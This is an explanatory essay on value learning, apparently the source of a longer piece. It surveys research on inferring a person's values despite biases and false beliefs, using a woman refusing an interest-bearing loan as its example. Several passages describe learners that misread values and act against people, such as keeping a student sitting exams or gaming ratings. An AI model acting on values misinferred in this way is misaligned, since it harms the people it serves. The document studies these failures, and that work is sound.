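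*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find out what is best for a person if and only if her most likely action in every situation is also the best one for her, however odd her lapses are. In effect, the learner assumes that Mara's most common choice is her best one, but whether it is her best one is what's in doubt.

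### False beliefs and temptation

A natural improvement is to give the learner a list of ways people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's values, beliefs and biases together. The program allows that people can have false beliefs and can discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

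With k = 1, $100 in 30 days counts as 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and $110 in 31 days counts as 110/32 ≈ 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the $100 counts in full and the $110 counts as only 55, so she takes the $100. A sophisticated person foresees that she will change her mind and plans around it, while a naive person doesn't foresee it.

The program considers many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and random noise. For each one, it calculates the probability of the observed behaviour and multiplies it by the combination's prior probability. One diner takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. If she knows what is open, the program infers that either her behaviour is very noisy or she is naive and preferred the café until she smelled the donuts. Another diner takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop,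 as a sophisticated person would, but she might instead have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

In a third case, a diner chose donuts on two trips out of three and took the long detour to the café on the other. Counting her choices would suggest that she prefers donuts. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 people Evans and colleagues asked thought so too. Both figures are only slightly above half. Because the diner was fictional and had no preference to discover, they show only that the program's inferences resemble people's.

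A value learner can misjudge what someone cares about if it doesn't account for one of their biases. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who had nine days to finish a tedious task and put it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task, while one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of that.

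Mara's learner could add "she believes the debt will double" to its list. But suppose this belief and a real objection to interest would each make her refuse 99 per cent of the time. Then every refusal supports both explanations equally, and however often she refuses, the odds between them stay at the odds the programmer set at the start. They can shift only if the learner observes something more likely under one explanation than the other, such as what she does after reading the repayment schedule. And if the true cause is panic, which isn't on the list, the learner will divide its confidence between two wrong explanations.

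### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so researchers have tried to make the learner infer them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that modelled only impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and a machine that acted on this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

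They used a neural network as the planner and trained it on behaviour. Because the no-free-lunch theorem made some assumption necessary, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions separately.

One assumption was that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. From those tasks, the network learns how her actions follow from what she wants. The researchers then freeze the network and search for the rewards that would make it behave as she did in the remaining tasks. The other assumption was that she is close to perfectly rational. Under this assumption, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then the researchers adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour.

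They tested these methods on twelve kinds of simulated people, some impatient, overconfident or too cautious, moving through small mazes. The table gives the reward a machine collected by acting on the values it had inferred, and how often each method predicted the moves of a simulated person who made no errors. The predictions look poor partly because several moves are often equally good.

| How the learner gets its planner | Average share of the maximum reward | Correct predictions for the error-free person |
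|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67% | 61% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 60% |
| Learns it from tasks with known wants | 90% | 62% |
| Learns it, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learns it from scratch, together with the rewards | 3% | 72% |

In the last row, where the network had no starting point, it became the best predictor of the error-free person's moves but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. This result is a measured example of Christiano's point about predictive accuracy.

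Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it relied on a neural network, which is only a rough planner. For the error-free person, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the network trained on known wants recovered 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the errors, at least with the networks of the time.

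Both further assumptions are problematic in Mara's case. If she is close to rational, a rule she has kept all her life is more likely to be a conviction than a panic, so that assumption largely answers the question by itself. The alternative requires some decisions in which somebody already knows what she wants. Filan mentions a method from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one. This gives the learner known stakes in an experiment, but some people who refuse interest on religious grounds also refuse to gamble.

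### Mistakes in goals, plans and actions

If someone takes one step out of her front door and turns back for her keys, we assume that she stepped out without meaning to. If she gets as far as the bus stop, we assume that she forgot to plan. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to capture such judgments with a model in which a person can briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, plan too few steps ahead, or do something she didn't intend.

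In one experiment, people watched a figure in a maze try to collect one of three gems. In one run, it wasted a key on the first door and could no longer reach the red gem. The observers could see that it would fail, but still recognized that it wanted the red gem. A Boltzmann model's estimate of the goal shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the figure could now reach without a key.

In another experiment, the figure stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and at one point spelled "paer". People took this as a misspelling of "pear", but the Boltzmann model favoured "reap" because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the runs, the fuller model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including plain slips in the maze.

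This model comes closer than the others to the idea that a principle can misapply a person's deeper aims. "Never borrow at interest" might be a faulty version of "never deal with people who exploit the poor", much as "paer" is a misspelling of "pear". But the observers had a list of the five possible words and the figure soon corrected its spelling, whereas nobody has a list of correct principles and Mara has never corrected hers. The model also treats a person's original goal as fixed from the start and never mistaken, so if Mara's original goal is to avoid interest, the model has nothing to correct.

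### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what suits them. Even if a person's losses from these mistakes fade with experience, an observer can't tell how much she prefers her best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this using the example of someone who takes the same option every time. She would lose nothing if that option were the only good one, or if all the options were equally good. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate of her values must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

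An observer can recover much more from a *Boltzmann learner*. Such a person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of what each option is worth to her, and those estimates converge on the true values. Once they have nearly converged, the observer can run the formula backwards:

value of a − value of b = (1/β) × ln(how often she takes a ÷ how often she takes b)

Suppose that when something breaks, Mara uses her savings 60 per cent of the time, borrows from her sister 30 per cent of the time and takes a fee-based loan 10 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the inferred value of using savings is ln 2 ≈ 0.7 higher than that of borrowing from her sister, which is in turn ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than that of taking the loan. Her early choices, which she made before she knew what suited her, matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the total error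 under which the average error can shrink towards zero, as long as she learns fast enough and no option becomes vanishingly rare.

A person who keeps making mistakes reveals more about her values than one who stops. Each time Mara takes a worse option, she gives some indication of how much worse it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) has an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her move doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so anyone who knows she is an optimist can tell which one she prefers.

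The method fails on the choice that matters most here, whether to take a loan at interest. Its guarantee holds only after the person has tried every option at least once. Mara has never signed for such a loan, so the formula would require taking the logarithm of zero. The guarantee also assumes that her estimates eventually become correct, which would be false if a panic never wore off.

### When the model of error is wrong

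No model of human error will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small inaccuracy does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that in principle it can make a learner's estimate of a person's values badly wrong. Suppose a person can choose any amount to save each month, and the learner has seen her choose a few. However closely the learner's model resembles her, the remaining difference could give its estimate a squared error more than half the largest possible. That difference could be an abnormally strong attraction to the exact amounts the learner happened to see.

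Real people are unlikely to be like that, and Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. They assume, roughly, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × gap between the model and the person

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the gap is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error.

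They checked this with simulated biases and with ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimates of what the players wanted improved steadily as the researchers made its model of them more accurate. This is encouraging, but the learner only had to infer where the players wanted to land.

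Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If signing is worth +0.001 to Mara and the learner estimates −0.001, the numerical error is tiny, but the learner has her preference backwards. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

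Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, using a measure that compares how reward functions rank whole courses of action. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how a person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred values will resemble the real ones.

Suppose, for example, that Mara values £1 next year at 96p today, but the learner assumes 95p. At the learner's rate, a bonus of £950,000 today and a charge of £1 million next year cancel out, so the learner could add both to its account of what signing means to her without changing any of its predictions. At Mara's own rate, the two together are a loss of £10,000, much more than the £1,600 she would gain from the boiler. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary by far more than this one-penny difference.

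Skalse and Abate accept that a learner might avoid the problem by ruling out implausible reward functions, such as one with a million-pound charge, provided it doesn't also rule out the true one. Their result and that of Hong and colleagues both describe the worst case, and the two papers differ mainly on how reassuring that is. The optimism of Hong and colleagues seems justified for a video game. It seems less justified for Mara, because their limit applies when the model of her is nearly right, which it isn't if it mistakes panic for conviction.

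Skalse and Abate's earlier paper showed that some errors do no harm, since a Boltzmann model with the wrong β can still rank every course of action correctly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines a different kind of error. Its learner can't see the full state of the world and must rely on estimated beliefs about it. Errors in those beliefs add a term to the upper bound on the error in the inferred values, on top of the usual term for having too little data.

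### Letting a language model find the bias

Developers who train language models on people's comparisons usually rely on the Boltzmann formula with a single β for everyone. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each choice its own β. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

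β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose its influence, and k controls how abruptly this happens. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly counts.

In the main test, three-quarters of the training choices were deliberately biased. A model trained with a fixed β then answered correctly less than 2 per cent of the time. Training with the judge's help raised accuracy to 67.6 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for the same model before any of this training. The gain depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases it recognized more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for those it recognized little better than chance.

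These questions had known correct answers. In one well-known example, most people who read about Linda, a former student activist, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. There is no similar rule for deciding whether Mara should borrow.

Suppose a judge assesses Mara's refusals anyway, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If it assigns a 90 per cent chance that they come from an irrational fear of debt, β falls to about 0.02, and ten refusals favour the objector over the money-saver by only 1.4 to 1. If it assigns a 10 per cent chance, β is about 0.98, and the same ten refusals favour the objector by more than 300 million to 1.

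Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But there are also experiments on debt, including the one in which people avoided a contract because someone had called it a loan. If the model took these experiments into account, they would be a reason to discount Mara's refusals, and equally those of a woman who had thought about interest for years and concluded that it was wrong.

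Whoever writes one of the other models also decides in advance, though less openly, which of Mara's principles can count as mistakes. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can't treat a rule she never breaks as a mistake. The program of Evans and colleagues can treat such a rule as a mistake if it comes from a false belief or from impatience, but not if it comes from fear.

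## Testing the factual beliefs under a principle

If Mara is wrong about what the boiler loan costs, she can see from a repayment schedule that the total is about £3,400. It is harder for a value learner to find out whether her rule depends on another belief.

### Means and ends

Factual beliefs usually support a principle by making it look like a good way to get something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, they are an end for her, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, they are a means, and the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. She would give them up on learning that they did nothing for her health only in the second case.

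De Font-Reaulx gives a formula that keeps the two apart:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what an outcome o is worth to a person for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much she thinks o improves her prospects for some other thing x that she cares about. Miriam doesn't value a flu vaccination for its own sake, so its r is zero. If avoiding flu is worth £100 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the vaccination is worth £10 to her. If she thinks she is already immune, it is worth nothing to her.

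Mara might instead expect her debt to double, so that she would repay £6,000 to save £5,000 on gas. She would then think signing loses her £1,000, though it would really gain her £1,600. What she does after someone corrects her depends on how much she minds paying interest for its own sake.

| Mara's objection to interest | Value of signing, as she sees it now | Value of signing after the correction |
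|---|---|---|
| None | −£1,000: refuses | +£1,600: signs |
| Worth £1,000 to her | −£2,000: refuses | +£600: signs |
| Worth £5,000 to her | −£6,000: refuses | −£3,400: refuses |

If she signs, she was refusing because of the false belief. She may still object to interest, but too mildly to turn down this loan. A system that inferred from her signing that she cares only about money would mispredict her next decision if the next loan would save her only £500.

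If she still refuses, she may have a strong objection, she may feel a panic that persists even when she knows the correct numbers, or she may not believe the person who corrected her.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous for a learner to treat a means as an end, even though the learner is still helping the person towards something she wants. Their main example has the same structure as this story. A student has three kinds of day. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, an exam day −1 and a graduation day 100. On each ordinary day she has a 1 in 100 chance of getting into an exam. The day after an exam she can either graduate, and then return to ordinary days, or sit another exam. If she always graduates, she averages about 0.97 a day.

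Her assistant values an exam day at 5 because she is so keen to get into exams. It calculates that she would average about 1.03 a day by graduating at every opportunity and 5 by sitting exams forever. It therefore keeps her in the exam hall, where she actually gets −1 every day, the worst average possible.

To say how far a learner has merged means and ends, Marklund and colleagues compare its reward function with a mixture:

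(1 − β) × reward + β × value

A situation's reward is what it is worth for its own sake, while its value also counts what the person can expect to follow from it. A learner with β = 0 keeps the two separate. The paper proves that for any fixed β above 0, a machine in this example does the worst possible thing once the final reward is large enough and rare enough.

A standard way of learning from comparisons can produce the largest possible β. It assumes that people judge a short sequence of events only by the rewards within it. If they also think ahead, and the sequences they compare are one step long, then with unlimited data the learner recovers their values and mistakes them for rewards.

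Marklund and colleagues find a real case in a 2018 experiment, in which a program played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using rewards learned from people. A player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Although the theorem covers only the three-state example, Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the end is rarely reached and the means is easy to repeat. Refusing loans is easy to repeat, so if Mara refuses them only to stay solvent and a learner mistakes refusing for her end, the learner could keep bringing her loans to refuse.

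### Giving expectations their own term

A learner can avoid this by modelling what people expect separately from what they want. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a sequence of events as follows:

score = rewards during the sequence + what the person expects afterwards

Their example is a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure. Someone who wrongly thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may want the robot to go left, even though that leads to a dead end. A learner that assumes she knows the layout will infer that she likes the left-hand edge. A learner with a separate term for her expectations can instead infer that she thinks the treasure is close to that edge.

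Marklund and Van Roy prove, under two assumptions, that if a set of rewards and expectations fits all of a person's choices between such sequences, the rewards correctly rank whole futures for her, even if her expectations are false. The formula suggests why. When two sequences end in the same situation, the expectations are the same, so they cancel out. Mara could compare two histories that both leave her with a new boiler, the same savings and no debt. In one she paid £400 in interest, and in the other a £400 fee. If she prefers the fee, a false belief about what will happen next can't be the reason. Panic could still be the reason, because it isn't an expectation, and the learner would count it among her rewards.

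### Modelling what a person believes

In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They gave it good ratings, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025) argue in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a learner that knew what those people believed could tell that the good ratings were for grasping.

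They assume that people judge things by their features. A person's rating of an option is

Σ (how much of each feature she believes it has) × (how much she values that feature)

The option's true worth to her is the same sum with the real amounts instead of the believed ones. The learner receives the features, the real and believed amounts, and her ratings, and has to infer how much she values each feature.

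Mara's loan has two features that matter, money and interest. Let m be the value she puts on £1,000 and i the value she puts on paying interest. She thinks the loan will lose her £1,000, and rates it at −6, so

−m + i = −6

Many pairs of values fit this, including m = 6 with i = 0, and m = 1 with i = −5. The learner therefore asks her to rate a £1,000 repair bill, which involves no interest. The loan would actually gain her £1,600. If she rates the bill at −1, then m = 1 and i = −5, so the loan is worth 1.6 − 5 = −3.4 to her, and the system should leave it alone. If she rates the bill at −6, then m = 6 and i = 0, so the loan is worth 6 × 1.6 = 9.6 to her, and somebody should explain the terms.

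The method depends on knowing what the person believes. A woman with m = 1 and no objection to interest might rate the loan at −1 because she expects to lose £1,000. A learner that assumed she knew the real terms would solve 1.6 + i = −1, find i = −2.6, and wrongly infer an objection to interest equivalent to losing £2,600.

Lang and Forré work out exactly what such ratings leave open. Some changes to a person's values would not alter any rating she gave. If a change of this kind would alter the true worth of something that could happen, the learner can't rule it out. In symbols, the remaining ambiguity is

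Λ(ker ℰ ∩ 𝒱)

where ℰ turns values into ratings, ker ℰ is the set of changes that make no difference to those ratings, 𝒱 is the set of values that the learner considers possible, and Λ turns values into true worth. The ambiguity vanishes if combinations of the features that she believed she saw can reproduce the real features of everything that could happen. The repair bill did this for Mara by showing her money without interest.

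A false belief can keep a person's ratings from showing what she values. In one of their examples, a person rates pieces of computer code, and only one piece contains a security flaw, which she misses. Her ratings then contain no information about how much she minds such flaws, and a learner could even infer that she likes them. Adding another piece with a flaw that she does notice provides the missing information, even though she still misses the first flaw. So the learner doesn't have to correct every false belief, as long as it has an accurate model of them.

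Realistically, the learner won't know them exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model also works if it can represent everything the true model can and has no ambiguity of its own. They propose that future experiments build such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain most of the concepts people use.

A learner can also do the reverse and infer beliefs from known values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of tennis servers, who we can safely assume want to win the point. Mara's learner has no known values to start from.

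### When actions hide a bias

People don't always take in the evidence that would correct them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people whose mistakes fade as they learn, but someone who misreads her own experience may never learn. Biechy and colleagues ask whether an observer could notice this.

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed success rate that she doesn't know. Statisticians call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine. After each choice, she sees whether it succeeded and updates her beliefs about that option. To choose, she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw, so she keeps trying options she is unsure about. The observer sees her choices but not their outcomes.

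A user with a *static* bias misreads outcomes at fixed rates. She registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate μ therefore appears to succeed at rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an option that works 60 per cent of the time seems to work 51 per cent of the time.

An unbiased user would choose in the same way in a world where that option really does work 51 per cent of the time and the rates of all the other options have shifted by the same formula. If both users start with the same beliefs, each is equally likely to make any given first choice. Whatever they choose, they are equally likely to register a success, so their beliefs change in the same way and their choices have the same probabilities in every later round. An observer who sees only the choices therefore stays exactly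 as sure that the user is biased as it was at the start. In simulations of up to 800 choices, trained classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

Some static biases make good options look bad and bad ones look good, which is worse than slightly blurring the difference. A user with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, for example, would come to favour the worst option, and her choices would look just like those of a sensible person in a world where that option was the best.

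The proof assumes that the observer does not know how the choices turned out. In the same simulations, an observer who saw the real outcomes could tell the users apart. Mara's learner has this advantage with the loan, because it can read the agreement, but not with an outcome like peace of mind, which only she experiences.

### A run of forced failures

The more a user with *confirmation bias* expects an option to succeed, the more likely she is to register its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that she may stick with an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, she lost 17 times as much as an unbiased user over 1,000 rounds. Nobody knows whether an observer could detect this bias from her choices alone.

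The observer can detect this bias by making an option the user is already confident in fail several times in a row. Suppose she estimates its success rate at 5/6, with about as much evidence as six trials would give her. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5/22, or about 0.23, while a user who registers every failure as a success raises hers to 21/22, or about 0.95. On the next round, the unbiased user will probably switch to another option and the biased one will probably stay, so the observer classifies the user as biased if she stays.

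Biechy and colleagues prove that, for any error rate above zero, a finite number of failures is enough if the user was sufficiently confident at the start. By their formula, 260 failures are enough for an error rate of 10 per cent. In simulations, the observer needed 16 rounds to reach 95 per cent accuracy when it could also dictate the user's choices, and 27 when it could only spoil choices that she made freely.

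The test can fail completely for a static bias. If the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she sees forced failures exactly as the unbiased user does, and the two keep acting alike. If v is above 0, forced failures affect the two users differently, but it is an open question how well the test would separate them and which interventions would work best.

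A more serious difficulty for Mara's learner is that everyone in this model wants the same thing. A person who liked an option for its own sake would also stay with it through 16 failures, and the observer would classify her as biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only within the model, and that habits or changing goals might explain real choices.

They also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Whether a system may run even milder tests on people is a separate question. An honest test for Mara might use real accounts of neighbours who repaid their loans on schedule. If she thinks that debts double, a few dozen such accounts should change her mind, unless she explains each one away as luck. If she does, she will keep refusing the loan, but so would someone who believes the accounts and objects to interest. The learner would therefore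 have to find out what she now expects the loan to cost, as well as whether she signs. If she says £3,400 and still refuses, neither ignorance of the cost nor confirmation bias explains her refusal.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx suggests that a learner could often predict what someone values from their other values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's probable interest in staying healthy, without having watched the cousin avoid scorpions. Most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour, so a learner that relied only on observed choices would miss it.

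The same reasoning can test an explanation of a principle, because different reasons for a rule have different consequences elsewhere. If Mara objects to all interest, she should also refuse to earn it on her savings. If she instead thinks that debts double, or panics about owing money, she has no reason to refuse it. So if she has collected interest for years without concern, the learner should doubt that she objects to all interest. She may object only to charging people who need the money, and then she should mind payday loans more than mortgages. Or she may object to all interest but never have noticed that her savings account pays it, in which case she is misapplying her own principle.

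This kind of evidence is valuable because it doesn't require tricking anyone or waiting for another loan. But it works best for things people want as a means to something else. The learner can predict that Miriam wants the vaccine from her desire to avoid flu, which most people share. It can't derive an unusual end in the same way. If nothing else Mara wants explains her refusals, the learner could attribute the unexplained part to r(o), as a value she holds for its own sake, but the same part would be unexplained if she refused out of panic.

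### Beliefs that nobody can check

Some principles rest on beliefs that no repayment schedule could correct. A woman might think there is a 1 per cent chance that God will punish her for paying interest, and consider that punishment as bad as losing £1 million. Her expected loss from signing is then £10,000, far more than the £1,600 she would gain. Like the woman who thinks that debts double, she has a belief about what will happen to her, and she might borrow if she lost it. The learner can show the other woman a calculation, but it has no evidence to show this one. If it set the 1 per cent to zero, it would be acting on its designers' religious views instead of hers.

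Marklund and Van Roy's theorem also doesn't cover her belief. They assume that people think the effects of present events eventually fade, but someone who expects eternal punishment thinks they last forever.

The learner should treat a belief it can't check as a constraint to work around, and say openly if it doesn't share the belief. The drawback is that some of these beliefs are false and people lose money because of them, but the learner has no evidence for working out which ones.

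### Beliefs that mix fact and value

"Interest exploits the poor" is partly a factual claim. The learner can check who owns the lender, what it charges and whether its borrowers have other choices. If the credit union belongs to Mara's poorer neighbours and returns its profits to them, she may decide that this loan isn't exploitative. But she could accept all of those facts and still think that charging people for being short of money takes advantage of them. The remaining disagreement would then be about what counts as taking advantage, and the learner would have no more facts to check.

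In Lang and Forré's framework, a designer could easily hide such a disagreement. They point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", can represent anybody's ratings. In that model, Mara's values are ordinary, but she believes that the loan contains less goodness than it does, so every moral disagreement with her becomes a factual error on her part. Lang and Forré set this model aside because using it requires already knowing how good everything is. A designer who listed "exploitation" as a feature, and decided in advance how much of it each loan contains, would turn disagreements about exploitation into factual errors in the same way.

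Moral realists might reply that there are facts about exploitation and goodness, and that Mara can be wrong about them. Even if that is true, the learner can't look them up as it can look up an interest rate. It is safer to break the belief into parts, correct the parts that anyone could verify, and leave the rest among her values. People will disagree about which parts belong in which group, but fewer will disagree about facts such as what the credit union charges.

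### Principles that outlive their reasons

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), observed that people first want money for what it will buy and can come to want it for itself. Principles can change in the same way. Mara's grandmother might have lost her home to a lender whose debts really did double, and taught her family never to borrow at interest. Mara grew up with the rule and still refuses to borrow at interest, even though she knows her own lender is nothing like that one.

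In De Font-Reaulx's terms, the rule began with an r of zero and a large Impact, and over two generations the Impact vanished while r grew. The rule originated in a belief that is false of modern lenders, but Mara doesn't hold that belief, so correcting it would change nothing, and her principle isn't mistaken by the factual standard. Many sound principles began with bad reasons, so a learner shouldn't conclude that the rule is a mistake just because it can trace the rule back to a false belief.

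She might still be following the rule out of a habit she has never examined. She would refuse the boiler loan whether she has come to value the rule for itself or has never asked why she follows it, and she believes nothing false about the loan in either case. If someone told her where the rule came from, she might keep it in her grandmother's memory, or she might apply for the loan.

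## Asking people to reconsider

The learner could also show Mara that one of her choices conflicts with a rule she accepts, and see which of the two she gives up. Whichever she gives up was a mistake by her own standards.

Mara has never broken her rule about borrowing, so the learner would have to look for a conflict elsewhere, such as the interest on her savings. If she saw that her account paid her £40 last year, she might move the money, abandon or narrow her objection to interest, or change nothing. Economists have studied such reactions for decades, mostly with gambles, because gambles let them state both the rule and the conflict exactly.

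### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put hypothetical gambles to Leonard Savage, an American statistician with his own theory of rational choice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out the version Savage later published. A person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, then separately between Gambles 3 and 4. The prize depends on which of a hundred lottery tickets is drawn.

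| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 2** | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 3** | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| **Gamble 4** | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4. Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain, while Gamble 2 adds a 10 per cent chance of a much bigger prize but also a 1 per cent chance of nothing. With Gambles 3 and 4 they will probably win nothing anyway, so they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

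These choices violate the *independence axiom*, under which anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a mixture of A and some third gamble to the same mixture of B and that gamble. Here A is $500,000 for certain and B is a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. In each pair, the person chooses between an 11 per cent chance of A and an 11 per cent chance of B. The other 89 per cent pays the same whichever gamble the person picks, $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second.

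The conflict also shows up in the arithmetic. Let u be the value a person puts on a prize, with u(nothing) = 0. If she chooses by average value, preferring Gamble 1 means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

and so 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 means exactly the reverse, so no values fit both choices.

Savage himself chose Gambles 1 and 4. He then laid the prizes out by ticket, as in the table, and saw that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference to either decision. He asked himself whether he would swap $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000 and found that he wouldn't. So he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that in doing so he had corrected an error.

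Infante and colleagues point out that the axiom required him only to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. He decided between these pairs by considering another choice he felt more confident about. This was reasonable, but nothing shows that it led to the one right answer, and Allais thought the original choices were already reasonable.

### What people do when they see a conflict

Savage had a theory to defend, so his change of mind is weak evidence of how other people would respond. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of the problem and then an argument against whatever they had chosen. People who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument, and people who had followed it read Allais's. When they chose again, the Allais pattern was still the most common. But the group was small and no money was at stake.

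Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first 60 people violated the axiom, and 32 of them switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to violating it after reading Allais's. The number of violators therefore went from 60 to 61. An experimenter who had presented only Savage's argument might have concluded that violations are mistakes that people gladly correct.

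The arguments did reduce one kind of violation. Some people had reversed the Allais pattern, taking the riskier gamble in the first pair and the safer one in the second, and the experimenters knew of no argument for these choices. Sixteen people switched from that pattern to following the axiom, and only two switched the other way. Asking people to reconsider may work best for removing choices that nobody can defend. It would probably expose a wrongly ticked box on Mara's loan form, but a long tradition of argument supports her refusal.

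An argument from an experimenter can also put pressure on people to agree. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid this by letting people commit to rules before they saw any gambles. They offered 110 people, mostly students, six standard rules of rational choice, including independence. If someone adopted a rule, the rule determined a choice for her, with real money at stake. They also offered the opposite of each rule, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. On average, about 85 per cent of people adopted each standard rule and about 10 per cent adopted each opposite.

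The participants then chose among gambles designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite for this part. The table gives the share of conflicts that ended in each way, leaving out a few in which people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed their choices and dropped the rule.

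| Rule in conflict with the gambles | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results support Savage. When people resolved a conflict between a standard rule and their choices of gambles, they usually kept the rule and changed the choices. They were much less likely to keep the absurd rules. For independence alone, though, they left 47 per cent of conflicts unresolved and changed their choices in only 34 per cent.

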